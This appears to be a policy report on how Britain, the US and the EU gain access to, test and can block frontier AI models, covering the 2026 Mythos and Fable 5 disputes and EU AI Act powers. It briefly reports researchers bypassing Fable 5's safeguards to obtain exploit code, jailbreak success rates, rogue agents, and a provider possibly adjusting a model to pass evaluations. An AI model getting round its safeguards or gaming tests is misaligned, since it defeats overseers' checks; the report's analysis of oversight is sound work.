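### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. It said only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute had not received the model. According to The Indian Express, AISI's letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

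De Zoete also wrote that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as adding that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This falls short of saying that AISI tests every major model.

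The Financial Times, relying on unnamed people, reported that Anthropic had skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's statement that developers had never before kept a major model from AISI until launch. That may be too strong, because a 2024 parliamentary report, described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that some developers had not given the institute access to their models despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer, narrower claim that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

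The reason for the refusal is less certain. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked for it, but had no confirmation. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed. The official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

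An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story. The White House did not immediately respond to reporters. Britain stressed in its public statement that it works closely with the US government, but it neither confirmed nor denied the request.

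The request probably happened, since anonymous officials in two governments described it. Its link to Mythos 5.1 is an inference from the timing. The official's description of the policy also doesn't explain how AISI had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier. Either the request came later, or US testers had already finished with that model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The announcement is the clearest confirmation on the record that testing was under way. But Gemini is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement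 does not establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Before it regained access, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last. Asked whether it would, he said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

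### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued for legislation. The cross-party committee of MPs praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The table, which draws on Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, pairs the ten gaps the committee identified with its main proposals.

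| Gap | Proposal |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits, with technical evidence from AISI |
| No statutory access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator can require it |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
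| No mandatory safety evidence before release | Developers substantiate their claims, and material changes trigger a new assessment |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Ministers introduce it |
| No power to restrict or halt a system | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
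| Inadequate liability and redress | The law clarifies who is responsible along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Ministers create protected reporting channels |

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Under its plan, AISI would supply evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, and the regulator would enforce that decision. The regulator would have at least four of the five powers: obtaining information, testing, setting conditions and stopping a system.

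Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. Two companies could therefore honestly describe equally risky models differently. Access alone does not solve this problem. A common threshold would make the companies' claims comparable, and independent verification would make them harder to exaggerate.

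A legal power to stop a model would be weaker for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines. A regulator cannot recall such a model once people have copied it widely, so any useful check has to come before release.

Other parliamentarians have made different proposals. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, calls for a single AI regulator with a wider remit that includes privacy and discrimination. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent human authorities. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and this one had none.

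### Would legal powers do more harm than good?

Voluntary cooperation has given AISI information that a law might not. A law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it is harder to compel engineers to share unfinished safeguards or speak frankly about their worries. If a finding could lead to a ban, developers' lawyers might want to approve every exchange, and AISI could end up with guaranteed access to less useful material.

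This risk is real, but AISI lost access to a major model in September while it had no legal powers, which weakens the argument. At least one developer, OpenAI, now supports mandatory safety requirements for frontier companies, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative*. OpenAI has an interest in this position because large developers can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. It might still oppose a particular British bill.

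Enforcement could also distort research, because scientists need to be able to publish uncertain results, while a regulator needs findings that will stand up in court. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece on the Labour-supporting website LabourList, proposed making AISI itself the regulator, which would combine the two tasks. The Commons committee's separate regulator would keep them apart, much as American transport investigators leave enforcement to the aviation regulator.

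Keeping AISI separate from the regulator also has drawbacks. If AISI has to pass all its findings to the regulator, developers may treat the two as one body. If it keeps them confidential, the regulator must repeat the tests and hire from the same small group of specialists as AISI. A bill would need to specify which findings AISI must share, for example only serious weaknesses that a developer has failed to fix by a deadline.

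The hardest objection to answer is that most frontier developers are based abroad. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, which gives developers that want British customers a commercial reason to comply. But the US government could forbid a developer to share its model, and British law would not override that order. The developer might also leave the British market. The EU has binding powers over models, yet in September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency only the older Mythos 5. A power to pause training would have even less reach, since most training takes place outside Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the most likely exception.

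A British access law would still be useful, because a developer that can now refuse AISI privately would have to comply, break the law, or state publicly that another government had forbidden it to comply. Ministers could then raise the matter with that government, and customers would know that British testers had not seen the model.

Some existing regulators think money matters more than new law. Witnesses from three of them told MPs and peers in February 2026 that their main constraint was capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The equality regulator's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. But the witnesses were discussing discrimination and other harms to rights, where laws already apply to the organisations that use AI. None of the three regulators can refuse approval for a new AI product, and more staff would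 not give them that power.

### The government's position

Labour promised binding rules before the 2024 election, but ministers have preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", where a business or public body applies it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister repeated this policy without answering directly (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan took the same position in April 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that this approach places responsibility on a system's users rather than its designers.

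Economic growth is part of the explanation. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker said that Britain feared impeding growth and that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down a model in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it.

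After the summer's AI agent break-ins, ministers sounded more willing to legislate. On 12 October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the changes would cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and reviews of what went wrong. AISI would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain rogue agents.

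Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, pointed out that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes her warning that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. This matters because a hospital can report that an AI agent entered its network, but only the developer is likely to know what instructions the agent had and how often it had behaved that way before.

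The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that AISI saw no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for substantially more powerful systems.

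Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four principles for it:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
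- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is asking other countries to agree on incident reporting and independent checks, but its own law does not require either from frontier developers. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, both of which they can refuse.

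The compact will also need support from governments that may not want it. G20 agreements are not normally legally binding, and in September President Trump dismissed the need for any guardrails beyond a strong president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham told MPs that it would be too late to wait until the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 to respond, and the Commons committee had already urged ministers not to let international talks delay safeguards at home. The only legislative change in Burnham's statement was an amendment to the cyber security bill that would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover the government's own services.

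## Who can block an AI model in the United States?

The US government has a centre that tests AI models before release but cannot block them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped two models using export controls, the rules on which goods and technology American companies may send abroad. Lawyers dispute whether those rules cover access to an AI model, and the department has never published the criteria it applied.

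### The testing centre

CAISSI, formerly CAISI, belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. President Trump also directed it to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan.

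In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the centre compared three of the Chinese developer's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When it used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that American AI "dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but Lutnick was using them to promote companies whose models the centre is supposed to check.

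In May 2026 the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements.

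The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order. The centre still wasn't publishing them in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff have continued to test models, but they cannot tell customers, outside researchers or the public what they find. The centre has no legal powers, so publication is its main way to put pressure on a developer that ignores a private warning.

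### Closer to the White House

On 12 October CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed sources but describe the same change.

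Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings inconvenient for the technology industry. They have some grounds for this, since the White House removed a director and stopped the centre's reports in 2026. An informal arrangement also makes interference harder to trace, because outsiders can't tell who is entitled to change a finding.

The counterargument is that the centre had little influence to lose. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to AI decision-makers. Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing body can still publish its results when it is close to the head of government, as Britain's AISI has done since it moved into the prime minister's office.

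The move could therefore make the centre more useful to the president, but outsiders cannot confirm this until the centre publishes again. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may value the centre's expertise, or it may prefer the centre, which cannot block its models, to the security agencies that might replace it.

### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 started the debate that led to the order. The model could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities, and some officials wanted to see such models before criminals or foreign governments could use them. Others feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory licensing and slow American companies. Trump abandoned a mild draft in May, and one source told Lawfare that the president "just hates regulation". Earlier drafts reportedly gave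 the government 90 days with a model before release. The final order reduced this to 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no criteria for choosing them.

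The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead this work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the order does not mention the testing centre. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Critics often cite the disclaimer in Section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

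### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

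The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases.

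Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic stood to benefit from its result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison because the models it used were already available. The government disclosed no specific threat that anyone could check.

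The government may still have had reason to worry about a minor bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. An official who saw one technique get past them might reasonably have wondered what else a determined attacker would find. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but accepted that someone probably would eventually.

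The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the letter. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Is using a model an export?

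The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
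- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries and uses, while the letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground.

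Both grounds also depend on whether letting someone use a model online counts as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that power.

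Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable 5 with using cloud software. A user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. However, export rules already exempt the finished, machine-readable form of ordinary software from controls on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the risk of copying should count for an AI model but not for other software.

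Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the department could instead control a model's individual answers, because an answer that someone needs to build a controlled product could itself count as controlled technology. That theory might support a narrower order, but the June letter restricted the models themselves and named no such product.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, the department could use the same legal theory again without any judge having ruled on it.

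### The terms of return

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but he did not mention any change to the limits on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

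Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised the testers help from its engineers and computing power for their research.

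This was enforceable oversight in the sense used here, because Anthropic complied despite objecting. The department obtained conditions and information by using its power to stop a model, whereas CAISI could only have requested them. But the two sides negotiated the terms in private, and the terms bind only Anthropic, so other developers can't use them to work out what the government expects.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

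While Fable 5 was offline, the White House offices that Cairncross and Kratsios lead asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

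OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June and gave the government their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The order against Anthropic doesn't fully explain why OpenAI agreed. A source told Axios OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order. The source also said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Even so, Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request.

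### Who made the decisions

Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law required no such review. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision came from the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named the testing centre.

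Transformer's account differs, saying that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but that the results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to Trump, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

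The two accounts can both be true, since officials may have received the centre's results and decided for other reasons. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were supposedly the reason for the order. Only Anthropic has reported the researchers' view, and the centre cannot confirm or correct it while the ban on publishing lasts.

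### A voluntary framework or a licensing system?

In August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. It therefore gives the US government little influence over Chinese developers, who publish some of the most capable open models and have less reason to seek its favour.

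In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments such as Britain's. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they faced a review.

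*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary only in name. The government sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets early access, and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licence, and that the threat of another export order keeps companies from refusing. He also warns that an administration could abuse the system politically, for example by secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

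The order's disclaimer is a limited answer to this charge because it says only that Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand an export licence ten days later without contradicting the text. A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer either, because Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised this reliance on executive discretion four days before the Anthropic letter.

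Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics, because in it an official publicly linked the voluntary review to a compulsory power. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order.

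Still, the review differs from ordinary licensing, in which the law forbids anyone to sell a product without approval, and applicants can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. No federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model, so a developer doesn't break federal law by skipping the review. But it does risk a sudden order under criteria it has never seen. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called this an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. It is sensible for a company with a very capable model to ask first, so the review works much like a licence in practice. The charge that it amounts to licensing would look weaker if a developer declined the review, released such a model and met no retaliation.

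### What the courts have allowed

Courts have ruled on a separate dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) records that Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits on the government's use of its models, and that the two sides had argued in public over AI safety in military and surveillance work. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products, but Anthropic can still sell to other customers.

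The Pentagon acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under Section 3252, a defence procurement law. It found that the Pentagon had misapplied the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

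On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the second designation, issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority accepted that Anthropic could influence its models because it trained them and could in theory send updates. It did not require proof that the company meant harm, and it rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

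The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, an argument the government had already made, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because one court saw retaliation and the other rejected the claim. The judges had differed in tone from the start. The California judge called the Pentagon "Orwellian" in March, and the appeals court worried in April about judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

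The government needs only one valid designation, so the California ruling gives contractors little protection in practice. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Most developers can update the models they host, and they use that ability to repair safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a court treats that ability as a security risk, the government has grounds to exclude almost any of them.

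Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

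Judicial review can be too slow to help the developer of a blocked AI model. The courts took five to six months to rule on the designations, while the export order kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. A developer facing such an order will usually get its model back online sooner by negotiating than by suing, even if it thinks the order is illegal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He also made Clayton the administration's AI czar, to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI. By early November the White House said Trump had formally established the force and asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

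The force may reduce the rivalry between the Commerce Department, the Treasury and Cairncross's office. That could have helped in June, when developers had to deal with several officials who wanted different things. But the White House has not announced any new legal power over developers. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could also make federal reviews even more secretive.

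### What Congress could change

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the testing centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would also authorise twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. If the bill became law, a future administration could not abolish the centre by executive decision, and the added security might help it recruit. But the centre's job would stay roughly the same, and it would still have no power to demand a model or delay a release. The bill only orders a study of whether the centre should have more authority and leave NIST. Unless Congress added specific protections, a president could probably still replace the director or restrict what the centre publishes.

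A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor, but they could ignore its recommendations. Because the draft would also override many state AI laws, it lost Democratic support and, in Transformer's view, almost all chance of passing in this Congress.

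The Atlantic Council proposes a clearer division of work, in which CAISSI would review models and BIS could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISSI. An emergency order against a widely used model would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

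These rules would have forced the government to explain itself in June. They might also have prevented it from acting, since nobody had shown that Fable 5 was causing broad harm. That may have been the right result, but if officials must wait for ongoing harm, they would act too late against a model that could cause a disaster the first time someone misused it. A standard based on serious and imminent risk would address this problem, though it would give officials more discretion. As in Britain, developers might share less with a testing body whose findings could lead to a ban, so the Atlantic Council recommends that the threshold for review not depend on information that companies volunteer.

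## What can the EU AI Office compel, and how has it used its powers?

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose AI model, test it, order changes, take it off the market and fine the company that supplies it. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. By late November it had publicly used only the power to demand information, sending requests to more than 30 companies. Because the Act lists these powers, companies that supply AI models in the EU can read in advance how a regulator might stop them, which Anthropic could not do in the United States in June 2026.

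The powers usually attributed to the AI Office belong to the European Commission. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts the work to the Office. The Office's staff talk to developers and evaluate models, while the Commission adopts the formal decisions. This arrangement limits the Office's independence because the Commission also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States.

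All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists several of these risks, including chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

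They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the Office can learn of it before having any reason to ask, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

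### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep and for any other information needed to check its compliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider's lawyers can send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it.

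Like other parts of EU law, the AI Act distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the Office supervises directly. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about such a system, but it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. It must answer a request made by formal decision.

Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of information request to model providers, and it says the provider "shall supply the information requested". The Office nevertheless titled its August letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. A company that ignored a letter could argue that the title made a reply optional, but the Act's wording would not support that argument.

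The Office can inspect an AI system provider's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 do not give it this power for models, so it relies on what the company tells it in writing until it begins testing the model.

### Evaluation and access to the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's answers are not enough to judge the provider's compliance, or when the Office needs to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

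The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted less than two weeks before its powers began. To request access, the Commission adopts a formal decision that sets the technical conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

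The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could work out which dangers the testers were looking for and prepare its defence, or adjust the model to pass the tests.

Britain's AISI has received some of the same access, including to models without guardrails, but only because developers agreed, whereas the EU can require it. The EU still needs a secure place to test models, because anyone who stole the weights could run them without restrictions. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

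The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with any provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing. These checks protect the evaluation's independence but may make recruitment harder, because developers are also likely to hire people who can test frontier models. Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the pool of qualified independent evaluators is already thin.

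### Orders and emergency measures

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure. The Commission can tell a provider to:

- comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

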